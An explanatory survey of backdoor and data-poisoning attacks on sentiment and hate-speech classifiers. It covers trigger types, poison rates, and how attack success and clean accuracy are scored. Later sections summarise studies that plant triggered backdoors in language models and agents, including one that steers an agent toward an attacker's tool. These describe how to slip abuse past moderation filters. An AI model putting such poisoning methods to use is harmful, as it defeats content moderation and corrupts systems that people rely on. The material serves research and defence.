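# Backdoor attacks on sentiment analysis and hate speech detection: how attack success, clean accuracy and stealth are measured

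## The two tasks and how a backdoor gets into a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, the texts are usually reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative". In hate speech detection, the labels separate hateful or offensive posts from acceptable ones, and a platform can use them to delete a post or queue it for a human moderator. Developers build both kinds of classifier by collecting thousands of texts that people have labelled by hand and training a model to reproduce the labels.

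In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with that training so that the model learns to give a certain label to any text containing a certain pattern, regardless of the rest of the text. The model handles all other texts as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### From training data to a flipped label

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes an attack on a film review classifier that many later papers use as their sentiment example. Dai and Chen took negative reviews from the training data, inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" at a random point in each, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and changed the label from negative to positive. Because the inserted sentence repeatedly appears with the label "positive", a model trained on this data learns to treat it as strong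 evidence for that label. The sentence works anywhere in a review because its position varied in training. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the sentence to a scathing review where it reads naturally, and the model returns "positive".

The same steps work against a moderation system. Suppose a platform trains its filter on tweets labeled "hate speech" or "no hate speech". The attacker adds some hateful tweets to the training data, each containing a meaningless token such as "cf" and labeled "no hate speech". The platform trains the filter, tests it on ordinary tweets and finds nothing wrong. Later the attacker posts abuse with "cf" somewhere in it. The filter labels the post "no hate speech" and it stays up, even though a human reader would still find it hateful.

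In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) write the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let *x* be a text, *y* its correct label, T(*x*) the same text with the pattern added, and *t* the label the attacker wants. The attacker wants a model *M* with *M*(*x*) = *y* on ordinary texts and *M*(T(*x*)) = *t* on altered ones. The two standard scores, clean accuracy and attack success rate, correspond to these conditions.

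### Triggers, targets and poisoned examples

The *trigger* is the pattern that activates the backdoor, such as the sentence about the 3D film or the stray "cf". The *target label* is the label the attacker wants for triggered text. In these two tasks it is usually "positive" and "not hateful" (some papers write "clean", "non-toxic" or "not offensive"). Hate speech datasets have unequal class sizes, so the choice of target label at least determines how many texts the attacker has to work with. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) states that the choice hardly matters, but it cites work by Dai and Chen, who tested only film reviews, with equal numbers of each class.

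The *poison rate* is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, *m*/*n* for *m* altered examples among *n*. Dai and Chen trained on 10,000 reviews, so a poison rate of 1% meant 100 altered reviews. Papers calculate the rate from different bases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) puts triggers into 10% of the examples *outside* the target class. That is 5% of the training set if the two classes are equal in size, but only about 1% if the target class is "not hateful" and one post in nine is hateful.

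Attackers also differ in which examples they alter. In *dirty-label* poisoning, they add the trigger to examples from outside the target class and change the labels to the target label, as in both stories above. In *clean-label* poisoning, they add the trigger only to examples already in the target class and leave the labels alone, so the poisoned review really is positive and the poisoned post really is harmless. In *mixed-label* poisoning, they add the trigger to examples chosen without regard to class and give them all the target label, so only some of the labels are false.

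Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, describe a tradeoff between dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Someone who inspects dirty-label data may notice a hateful tweet labelled "no hate speech" and become suspicious. Clean-label data contain no such mislabelled examples, but the attack is harder because the words of a glowing review already predict the label "positive", so the model gains little by also relying on the trigger. The BITE attack of Gupta and colleagues tries to overcome this by using many ordinary words instead of one odd one. It adds words like "just" and "really" to target-class examples until they are statistically tied to the target label.

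### Kinds of trigger

Five types of trigger recur in the literature. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the OpenBackdoor toolkit, illustrates most of them with one line from a film review: "well-shot but badly written tale set in a future ravaged by dragons".

Rare-word attacks, called BadNet after an earlier attack on image classifiers, insert a token that rarely occurs in normal English, such as "mn" in "tale set in mn a future". Fixed-sentence attacks, called AddSent or InsertSent, follow Dai and Chen and insert the same full sentence every time. Both kinds of attack keep the original words, but the inserted text can look obviously out of place.

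The other families rewrite the whole text. A syntax attack (SynBkd, from *Hidden Killer*) uses a paraphrasing program to force the text into an uncommon sentence structure, so that "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the style attack (StyleBkd), which rewrites the text in a recognisable style, such as that of the Bible, so that "badly written" becomes "grievously written". The newest family uses a general-purpose language model to rewrite the text, as in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. The rewriting itself serves as the trigger. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) rates such attacks as harder to notice than the alternatives but less effective than word triggers, because they depend on diffuse features like syntax and style.

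Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. In the example from Cui and colleagues, the syntactic version of the dragon review begins "although the story of the war was destroyed" and no longer contains the complaint about the writing. A model that stops labeling that text negative may be right, which makes the scores of every rewriting attack harder to interpret.

Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2021, but they are still used. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning*, from November 2026, tests its defence against BadNet, AddSent and the syntax attack.

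### Three ways to reach a victim

Cui and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker releases, since that determines what the attacker can control.

The attacker may release a poisoned dataset on which victims train their own models. The attacker controls the texts, the labels and the poison rate, but not which model the victim picks or how it is trained. Gupta and colleagues note that developers often take data from dataset hubs and user-generated sites without checking the provider. Dai and Chen also mention outsourced training and malicious insiders. The victim can read a dataset before using it, so the appearance of the poisoned examples and their labels matters a good deal in this case.

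A backdoor can also enter through a general-purpose pre-trained language model, which developers routinely download and adapt to their own tasks. An attacker who publishes such a model controls its weights and training but does not control the task it will be adapted to. At that stage there is only plain text and no labels, so the attacker cannot tie the trigger to a label such as "positive". Attacks of this kind instead tie the trigger to a fixed internal representation, and the label it produces depends on the victim's later training.

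An attacker has the most control when publishing a poisoned task-specific model, which is a finished sentiment or hate speech classifier. The attacker may control the data, the weights and the training procedure, and the poisoned examples never leave the attacker's machine. The victim either uses the model as it is or first trains it further on untampered data, a step called *clean tuning*. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied this case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Despite the title, their attacker knows the task. They suggest that an attacker could pretend to host a copy of a standard model, or offer one supposedly specialised for a particular field.

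Kurita and colleagues consider two attackers, one with the victim's dataset and one with only a *proxy dataset*, which is data for the same task from another source. Their attack has to survive the victim's fine-tuning on clean data, which is one reason for choosing rare words as triggers. Training changes a word's internal representation mainly when the word occurs in the data, so a token that almost never appears in the victim's texts keeps most of the attacker's changes. A common word would lose them and would also set off the backdoor by accident.

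### What an attacker would gain, and why these tasks became standard

An attacker in hate speech detection has a clear motive, which is to get a post past a toxicity filter. Kurita and colleagues simulated this by choosing "non-toxic" as their target label. The attacker writes the post, so they can add whatever trigger the backdoor needs, as long as the post keeps its meaning for its readers.

The attacker's motive is harder to explain for sentiment analysis. In the usual example, a seller wants complaints classified as praise to raise a product's average rating. But most complaints come from strangers, who won't add a trigger such as "mn" or a mention of a 3D film. The attack would need a trigger that customers use unprompted, perhaps the product's name. Cui and colleagues instead describe an attacker who wants to publish negative reviews that the model would otherwise block. This motive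 is coherent, but it treats the sentiment classifier as a kind of moderation filter.

Sentiment analysis is probably a popular test more because it is convenient than because it is realistic. The data are public, there are only two labels, and a flipped label on a review is easy to understand. There was also a precedent. *Hidden Killer* credits Dai and Chen's group with the first study devoted to textual backdoors, and that study used film reviews. Offensive-language detection had a large public competition in 2019. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results, which gave later researchers a well-known dataset and many scores to compare against. Toolkits such as OpenBackdoor then packaged both tasks together, and recent work still pairs them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*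 (Lyu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, runs its text attacks on sentiment analysis and toxicity detection across four models.

### The datasets and their class balance

Five datasets account for most of the results on the two tasks. Sizes below cover training, validation and test texts together.

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Average length in words | Class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 9,613 | 19 | Not listed in the backdoor studies' dataset summaries |
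| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 50,000 | 232 to 234 | Equal halves in the 20,000-review sample of Dai and Chen |
| HSOL | Tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon | 24,802 in full; 10,793 in OpenBackdoor | 14 (OpenBackdoor version) | Full set: 5% hate speech, 76% offensive only, 16.6% neither |
| HateSpeech | Sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront | 9,916 as published; 9,981 or 10,703 in backdoor studies | 18 to 19 (backdoor versions) | As published: 11.3% hateful, 86.1% not hateful, the rest unclassifiable alone |
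| OLID | Tweets found through keywords | 14,100 | 24 to 25 | 32.9% offensive, 67.1% not offensive |

Word counts vary with the counting method, usually slightly but sometimes more. Kurita and colleagues give average lengths of about 11 words for SST-2 and 32 for OLID, which they used to decide how many trigger words to insert.

The class shares need more care because backdoor studies seldom use exactly the data that the dataset papers describe. For OLID, the original shares still apply, since the training and validation texts in *Hidden Killer* add up to the original 13,240 training tweets and the test sets differ by only one tweet. But the name "hate speech" does not fit OLID's offensive class. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, count any profanity as offensive. Only 1,152 of their 4,640 offensive tweets target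 a group, the type they equate with hate speech, and 551 contain swearing aimed at nobody in particular.

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) introduced HSOL, a dataset built to separate hate speech from crude language. It labels each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The OpenBackdoor toolkit reduces these three labels to two and uses 10,793 of the tweets, fewer than half. The original dataset has only about 5,400 hateful and inoffensive tweets combined, so roughly half of the toolkit's version must be tweets that the original coders judged offensive but not hateful. The toolkit calls the task "toxic detection", which suggests that it counts these tweets as toxic. If so, a successful attack on HSOL often gets a vulgar tweet past the classifier rather than a hateful one.

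For HateSpeech the totals do not match. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, annotated 10,568 sentences and kept 9,916 after removing very short and very long ones. The version in BITE and in Kirci and Gursoy's study has 10,703, so the class shares published for the original dataset are only an estimate for it. Excluding sentences that fit neither class, 11.6% of the original dataset is hateful, so a program that called everything clean would be right 88% of the time. Kirci and Gursoy's untampered classifier built on BERT, the 2018 language model that much of this research attacks, was right 90% of the time on their version.

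An imbalance like this also limits the attacker, because dirty-label poisoning with "clean" as the target label can use only hateful posts. A poison rate of 20% on the 7,703 training texts that Kirci and Gursoy used would require 1,541 hateful posts, but de Gibert and colleagues found only 1,119 in their whole cleaned dataset. A clean-label attacker has several thousand harmless posts to choose from. Test sets also contain few hateful or offensive texts, which makes attack success rate less precise, since it counts only texts from outside the target class. OLID's test set has 240 offensive tweets, so a single tweet changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points.

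## What attack success and clean accuracy measure, and why both can be high

Attack success rate and clean accuracy come from two different sets of texts. For clean accuracy, the tester runs the backdoored model on the ordinary test set, with no trigger added, and counts the correct labels:

clean accuracy = ordinary test texts labelled correctly / all ordinary test texts

For attack success rate (ASR), the tester keeps only the test texts whose correct label is not the target label, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many the model now assigns to the target label:

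ASR = triggered non-target texts given the target label / all triggered non-target texts

Kirci and Gursoy define both scores this way. Kurita and colleagues call attack success the label flip rate, but they compute it on the development set, the held-out texts that researchers normally use for tuning.

In hate speech detection, counting posts that already belong to the target class can greatly inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a test set has 890 harmless posts and 110 hateful ones, and the target label is "not hateful". If the tester counted all 1,000 posts, a trigger that did nothing would score around 90%, because the model already labels most harmless posts "not hateful". Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe ASR only as measuring whether the model predicts the target label on inputs with the trigger, which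 leaves open whether target-class posts are excluded. They also use the name HSOL for de Gibert's forum sentences, while other papers use it for Davidson's tweets, so readers comparing scores have to check which dataset was used.

Even with the right denominator, ASR includes texts that the model would have misclassified without any attack, so it should be compared with the clean-model floor, which a later section covers. ASR also ignores how confident the model is. In one example from Kurita and colleagues, adding a single token raises the model's confidence that a scathing film review is positive from 0.10% to 100%. A review that moved from 49% to 51% would count the same.

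Papers differ more on how to score ordinary performance. Kurita and colleagues report accuracy for sentiment but macro F1 for toxicity and spam. The F1 score of one class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of texts the model correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. On the 1,000 posts above, a program that called everything "not hateful" would have an accuracy of 89% and an ASR of 100%, but a macro F1 of only 0.47. Kurita and colleagues had this kind of degenerate model in mind when they kept some untampered non-target examples in their poisoned training data.

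### How accuracy hides missed hate speech

Two hypothetical models classify the same 1,000 posts, none of which contains a trigger. The clean model catches 70 of the 110 hateful posts and passes 870 of the 890 harmless ones. The backdoored model passes the same 870 harmless posts but catches only 50 hateful ones.

| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 92.0% |
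| Recall on hate (share of hateful posts caught) | 63.6% | 45.5% |
| F1, "hateful" | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| F1, "not hateful" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The backdoored model makes over a quarter fewer correct detections than the clean model, yet its accuracy is only two points lower. When errors increase in one class only, accuracy falls by the drop in that class's recall multiplied by the class's share of the test set, which here is 18.2 points times 0.11, or 2.0 points. In a sentiment set with 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, the same loss of recall on negative reviews would add 91 errors and lower accuracy by 9.1 points, which a tester would be much more likely to notice.

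Kurita and colleagues also used a two-point limit when they tuned their attacks on IMDB, choosing the settings that worked best without lowering clean performance by more than that. On a balanced set such as IMDB, this limits the loss of recall in either class to about four points, provided the other class doesn't improve. On a set that is 11% hateful, the same limit would allow the backdoored model in the table. Macro F1, which they used for toxicity, makes the damage easier to notice, but a fall from 0.83 to 0.76 doesn't show which class got worse. Recall on the hateful class would show this directly.

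Unlike the researcher, someone who downloads a finished model has no clean twin to compare it with, so they have to decide whether 92% is normal. Kirci and Gursoy's clean models suggest the normal range on the HateSpeech data. Three BERT-type models scored 90.3% to 90.5%, and an LSTM, an older and smaller kind of network, scored 86.6%. If their test set has roughly the class shares of the original dataset, the LSTM did slightly worse than a program that never flags anything. A gap of two points is well within the differences between architectures.

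### What a rare trigger costs

The backdoor doesn't require the accuracy loss in the table, which is a side effect of the attack. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction *r* of ordinary texts, and the backdoored model gives the same labels as the clean one on all the others. Accuracy then falls by at most *r*, which happens if the clean model labels every text containing the trigger correctly and the backdoored model labels them all incorrectly.

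The actual loss of accuracy is usually smaller, because a text that already belongs to the target class still gets the correct label when the trigger fires. If a trigger occurs by chance in one post in 200, it fires five times in 1,000 posts. If about one in nine of those posts is hateful, as in the rest of the data, the expected number of errors is about half a post. A moderation filter with "not hateful" as the target label can therefore have a fairly common trigger without a noticeable drop in accuracy. In balanced sentiment data, about half of the accidental firings would be in texts outside the target class.

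The bound does not limit ASR. If *r* is close to zero, the texts that determine ASR are almost absent from the texts that determine accuracy, so the two scores can take nearly any pair of values. Kurita and colleagues came close to the ideal pair on SST-2. When the attacker had the victim's dataset, all three of their methods reached a label flip rate of 100%, with clean accuracies of 91.5%, 92.3% and 93.1%, against 92.9% for an untampered model. Plain training on poisoned data gave the lowest accuracy. The other two methods added a penalty to keep the poisoning from working against the victim's later training, and their higher accuracies suggest that much of the damage to ordinary performance is avoidable.

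### Spare capacity in the classifier

The bound shows that a model with high scores on both measures can exist, but not whether training will produce one. Manoj and Blum (2021) answer that question for two-class problems in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

A simple word-counting classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Ordinary reviews determine the weights of "dull" and "superb", but "cf" appears in none of them, so its weight can take any value without changing an ordinary prediction. If poisoned reviews push that weight high enough, the classifier labels every review containing "cf" positive. In geometric terms, each text is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, ordinary texts occupy only *s* of them, and the attacker uses one of the remaining *d* − *s*.

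Manoj and Blum generalise this with a quantity they call *memorization capacity*. For a family of classifiers, such as all possible settings of a network's weights, this is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that the family can label in any combination while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1. They prove that a successful backdoor attack exists exactly when the capacity is at least one for the inputs an attacker can create by adding triggers. If the capacity is *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

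For the linear classifier above, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. It drops to zero for linear classifiers passing through the origin when ordinary data fill a solid convex region, since no direction is left unused. Capacity can also exist without unused directions. Manoj and Blum consider numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a classifier that may switch its label more often than the correct labelling does. Although the data cover the whole range, the capacity is positive because the extra switches allow the classifier to mislabel isolated points.

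They also show that the attacker does not need to know the data. If a linear model has enough surplus dimensions and the two classes are clearly separated, a randomly chosen direction will usually work as a trigger.

On the order of (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε poisoned examples are enough, where ε is the permitted shortfall of ASR from 100%, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples, so in this theory an attack's success depends on the count of poisoned examples, and their share of the training set can be tiny. Large language models show something similar. A 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, summarised in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), needed about 250 poisoned documents for models of 600 million to 13 billion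 parameters, however much clean data surrounded them. But the formula isn't useful for predicting a poison rate, because BERT has about 110 million weights, and flexibility on that scale would make the formula's result far larger than the number of texts in any of these datasets. The measured curves in the next section are a better guide.

Text classifiers only partly meet the theory's assumptions. Class balance is not a problem, because Manoj and Blum only require each class to make up at least 2% of the data. They also assume that some classifier in the family labels every text correctly, but none comes close for hate speech, where Kirci and Gursoy's best clean models misclassify nearly one post in ten. The theory also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, whereas Kurita and colleagues, for example, just train BERT for three passes over the data.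 Finally, the trigger must leave the correct label unchanged and produce inputs that never occur in ordinary data. Inserting a nonsense token nearly meets both conditions. Rewriting a text with a different syntax or in a biblical style may change its meaning, and the resulting features also occur in ordinary text. The theory does not cover clean-label attacks, because it assumes that the attacker always relabels examples from the other class.

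One of their results concerns a learner that limits the size of its weights. If the trigger changes the input only slightly relative to the gap between the classes, no classifier within that limit can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set with zero loss. A defender could treat that failure as a sign of poisoning if the problem should be perfectly solvable. Some loss is normal in sentiment or hate speech data, so the sign would be hard to recognise.

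### Which triggers work, and at what poison rate

Manoj and Blum determine whether an attack exists, while Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study how well a particular trigger works. They represent each text as a vector *x*, which can be a network's internal representation, and the trigger as a fixed shift η added to *x*. Their attacker uses mixed-label poisoning, so each training example has the same probability ρ, the poison rate, of being shifted and given the target label.

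Let *p*(*x*) be how common ordinary texts are at point *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that an ordinary text there is hateful. It follows from these definitions that in the poisoned data the probability becomes

(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) / [(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) + ρ *p*(*x* − η)]

The two terms in the denominator count ordinary and poisoned texts at the same point. The fraction stays close to *f*(*x*) where ordinary texts far outnumber poisoned ones, which preserves clean accuracy, but it drops towards zero where most texts are poisoned, so the model learns to answer "not hateful" there. An attack scores high on both measures when the trigger moves texts to places where ordinary texts are scarce.

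A rare trigger can work at a low poison rate because most of the training texts that contain it come from the attacker. Suppose 1% of the training texts are poisoned and the trigger is a word found in one ordinary text in 1,000. The attacker then supplies about ten in eleven of the training texts containing that word. If the word occurs in one ordinary text in ten, the attacker supplies only about one in eleven, so the word is weak evidence for the attacker's label and the trigger needs a stronger attack. These figures are only a rough guide, since a real classifier uses more than one word.

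Wang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the poison rate, the direction and size of the shift, and the distribution of the clean data. For a shift of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data have no spread in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift along it can succeed. Such a direction is the unused dimension that Manoj and Blum describe, though they reach it by a different argument.

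Their definition of success is looser than it may sound. They measure a model's risk, which is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's risk on both clean and triggered data shrinks as fast as a clean model's. This definition ignores constant factors, so an attack would still count as successful if the poisoned model's risk were always twice the clean model's, even though the model's owner might well notice the difference.

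Of the theory's assumptions, the fixed shift fits text least well. Inserting the same token moves every text by the same amount in the word-counting classifier, but in BERT the token's effect depends on the words around it. A style or syntax attack also changes each text differently. Wang and colleagues also assume that examples of each class become steadily rarer farther from the class average, at least beyond some distance. Film reviews may instead form clusters by genre or length, with gaps between them. The attacker in their theory can only alter data, so the results don't cover someone who publishes a model with tampered weights. For data poisoning with rare words, the theory is a reasonable guide to what should matter, but it doesn't give ASR values for any particular classifier.

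### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that an attack can work because of the clean data, whereas in everything described above, clean data are at best neutral for the attacker. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment has nothing to do with classification. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained digits and no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same examples with 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael,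 and none when it didn't. (The German habit can travel through number lists because of a separate effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the unrelated output of a model that started from the same weights.)

Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When general instruction data replaced the number lists, the rate fell to zero. Removing the name also reduced the rate to zero.

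The effect also appeared without a German-speaking teacher. After training on 600 examples, each pairing a request from "Michael" with one of 208 outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to that name. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. Both figures come from an AI judge that Clarke and colleagues found to be lenient. In a third experiment, they trained the model on examples of gaming a grading criterion, under an instruction that asked for such behaviour. Mixing in normal answers raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

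Their only classifier recognises handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and trained the network on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it misclassified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, but at most 0.3% of digits without the patch. The clean images changed how far the backdoor spread to digits that had not been poisoned, while patched digits from 0 to 4 were nearly always classified as 7 with or without the clean images.

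Clarke and colleagues explain the effect using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

1. The model's tendency to show the trait is the sum of two contributions, *b*(task) from the kind of task and *b*(trigger) from the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, and the sum should equal the full trait, set here to 1.
2. The penalty for departing from the original model is *a*·*b*(task)² + *c*·*b*(trigger)². The task takes up most of a prompt and the trigger is just a name, so the model can express the trait through the task with a smaller change to its coefficients. That makes *a* much smaller than *c*.
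3. With poisoned examples alone, the data fix only the sum. The penalty is lowest when the trigger gets a share of *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the credit. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, that is about 3%.
4. A clean example contains the task without the trigger or the trait, so it pushes *b*(task) towards zero. With *n*(c) clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones to a degree *q*, between 0 and 1, the cost *a* becomes *a* + *q*·*n*(c). The trigger is now the cheaper explanation.

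With *n*(p) poisoned examples, the fraction of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger comes out as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*(p) + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*(c)))

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the same illustrative values, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. More clean data could raise *L* only to 0.77, because the number of poisoned examples limits it. The formula also reproduces the rise and fall when the total number of examples is fixed.

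Measurements inside the network fit this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the instruction to answer in German moves the model's internal state. In a model trained only on poisoned examples, Michael's name moved the state 100 units in that direction and other names moved it 51. In a model trained on a mixture, Michael's name moved it 600 units, while other names moved it almost at right angles to that direction. But the regression wrongly predicts that no number of poisoned examples will work alone, since 50,000 were enough for another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it. It also omits the training algorithm, although Gemma never learned the German backdoor with plain gradient descent.

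Clarke and colleagues tested neither sentiment analysis nor hate speech detection, and their formula for *L* doesn't apply directly to either. It assumes that the final test contains the trigger but not the training task, as when a model trained on number lists gets a conversational question. A hate speech filter does the same task in training and in use, so both the trigger and the task affect its output when it reads a triggered post. With 5,000 poisoned hateful posts and no clean ones, the same regression gives a shift towards "not hateful" of 0.99 on triggered hateful posts and 0.96 on untriggered ones. ASR would be high, but the filter would be useless and its owner would notice. Adding 100,000 correctly labelled hateful posts changes the shifts to 0.77 and 0.01, which suggests that clean data slightly weaken the attack and make it much harder to notice.

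One of their language-model experiments follows this pattern: training on risky financial advice alone made the model misaligned on every kind of prompt. When the bad advice carried a trigger and the training set also contained ordinary instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger. Standard poisoning experiments on sentiment and hate speech already include this contrast, because most of their training texts are untampered examples of the same task. The finding matters more to someone who checks a suspicious batch by training on it alone.

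In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (November 2026) poisoned the early training of AI agents so that they would learn to call a tool controlled by the attacker. ASR was at most 0.2% after that stage. Ordinary, untampered reinforcement learning then raised it to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out inputs. The tool could return correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the agent's own attempts. A classifier trained on fixed labels has no tool to call and no such reward, but for agents, a near-zero ASR midway through training is weak evidence of safety.

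## Experiments with poisoned training data

Theory can show that a backdoor is possible, but measuring how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a real classifier requires an experiment. Researchers alter a known share of the examples in an untampered dataset, train a classifier on the result, and compute attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. They then repeat the experiment with a different poison rate or labelling, keeping everything else the same.

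### The first curve: film reviews

Dai and Chen poisoned an LSTM's training data in their 3D-film attack, altering between 50 and 500 of the 10,000 IMDB reviews. They tested three lengths of the trigger sentence, measured attack success rate (ASR) on 300 triggered reviews and averaged the results over five runs.

| Poison rate | Altered reviews | ASR, 5-word trigger | ASR, 10-word trigger | ASR, 15-word trigger |
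|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 200 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 3% | 300 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The attack success rate (ASR) in the abstract, about 95% at a 1% poison rate, applies only to the longest trigger sentence. The shortest needed roughly twice as many poisoned reviews to match it. Going from 50 to 100 poisoned reviews raised ASR by 17 to 24 points, while going from 200 to 500 added less than two. At poison rates above 2%, the three sentences differ by about one point, or three of the 300 test reviews, which is too little to rank them.

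Clean accuracy hardly changed. The untampered model scored 84.5% and the poisoned models scored between 83.5% and 84.4%, with no clear trend as the poison rate rose.

In 2021 Xiaoyi Chen, Ahmed Salem and colleagues published BadNL, a group of attacks that use changed characters, inserted words or altered sentences as triggers. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* later retested the rare-word version on BERT, with 0.3% of the SST-2 training set, about 21 sentences, altered and relabelled. With so little poisoned data, the attack reached an ASR of only 52.8%. BERT's clean accuracy was 90.4% on SST-2 and 95.3% when the same attack targeted HSOL.

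### Four triggers on both tasks

Cui and colleagues tested many more combinations, training BERT on SST-2, HSOL and a news dataset with four triggers, poison rates of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20%, and clean, mixed or dirty labels. Most attacks came close to 100% ASR once the poison rate reached 10%. At the same poison rate and labelling, the fixed-sentence trigger usually had the highest ASR. Clean-label poisoning had a lower ASR than mixed or dirty labels. ASR was around 20% even with no poisoned data, which the next section discusses.

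The results for 10% mixed-label poison allow a direct look at the two tasks:

| Trigger | SST-2 ASR | SST-2 clean accuracy | HSOL ASR | HSOL clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | – | 91.1% | – | 96.0% |
| Rare word (BadNet) | 100% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Fixed sentence (AddSent) | 100% | 91.2% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Syntax (SynBkd) | 86.1% | 90.8% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Style (StyleBkd) | 77.3% | 90.3% | 70.4% | 94.5% |

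The inserted triggers succeed at or near the maximum rate on both datasets, so a poison rate of 10% is too high to separate them. Of the rewriting attacks, syntax scores 12 points higher on HSOL than on SST-2, and style scores 7 points lower. Part of the syntax attack's higher score on HSOL may come from damage to the text. Its rewrites kept less of the original meaning there than on SST-2, and a tweet that has lost its insult is easier to pass off as non-hateful.

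No attack lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.6 points. On HSOL, though, the style attack's 1.5-point drop raised the number of mislabeled tweets from about 99 to 137 in a test set of 2,485, an increase of more than a third. Cui and colleagues don't report recall for each class or variation between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the extra errors are missed abuse or false alarms, or whether some are due to chance.

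### What correct labels cost the attacker

A 10% poison rate and the ability to change labels are both generous assumptions about what an attacker can do. Lyu tested BERT with 1% of the training data poisoned, which is about 69 sentences for SST-2 and 58 tweets for HSOL. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger | SST-2, dirty-label | SST-2, clean-label | HSOL, clean-label |
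|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.9% (90.8%) | 21.8% (90.1%) | 12.4% (94.4%) |
| Fixed sentence | 99.8% (91.4%) | 57.6% (91.1%) | 10.0% (94.8%) |
| Syntax | 60.8% (91.0%) | 36.1% (91.5%) | 58.6% (95.3%) |
| Style | 60.9% (91.2%) | 38.4% (90.1%) | 39.3% (95.1%) |

Sixty-nine poisoned sentences with false labels are more than enough to make a rare word work as a trigger. With correct labels, the same word nearly fails, and the attack success rate for a fixed sentence drops by over 40 points. The success rates of the syntax and style attacks drop less, but they were lower to begin with, and some of the remaining success may come from the rewriting itself rather than the backdoor. Clean accuracy stays about the same whether or not the backdoor works, so it doesn't show whether an attack succeeded.

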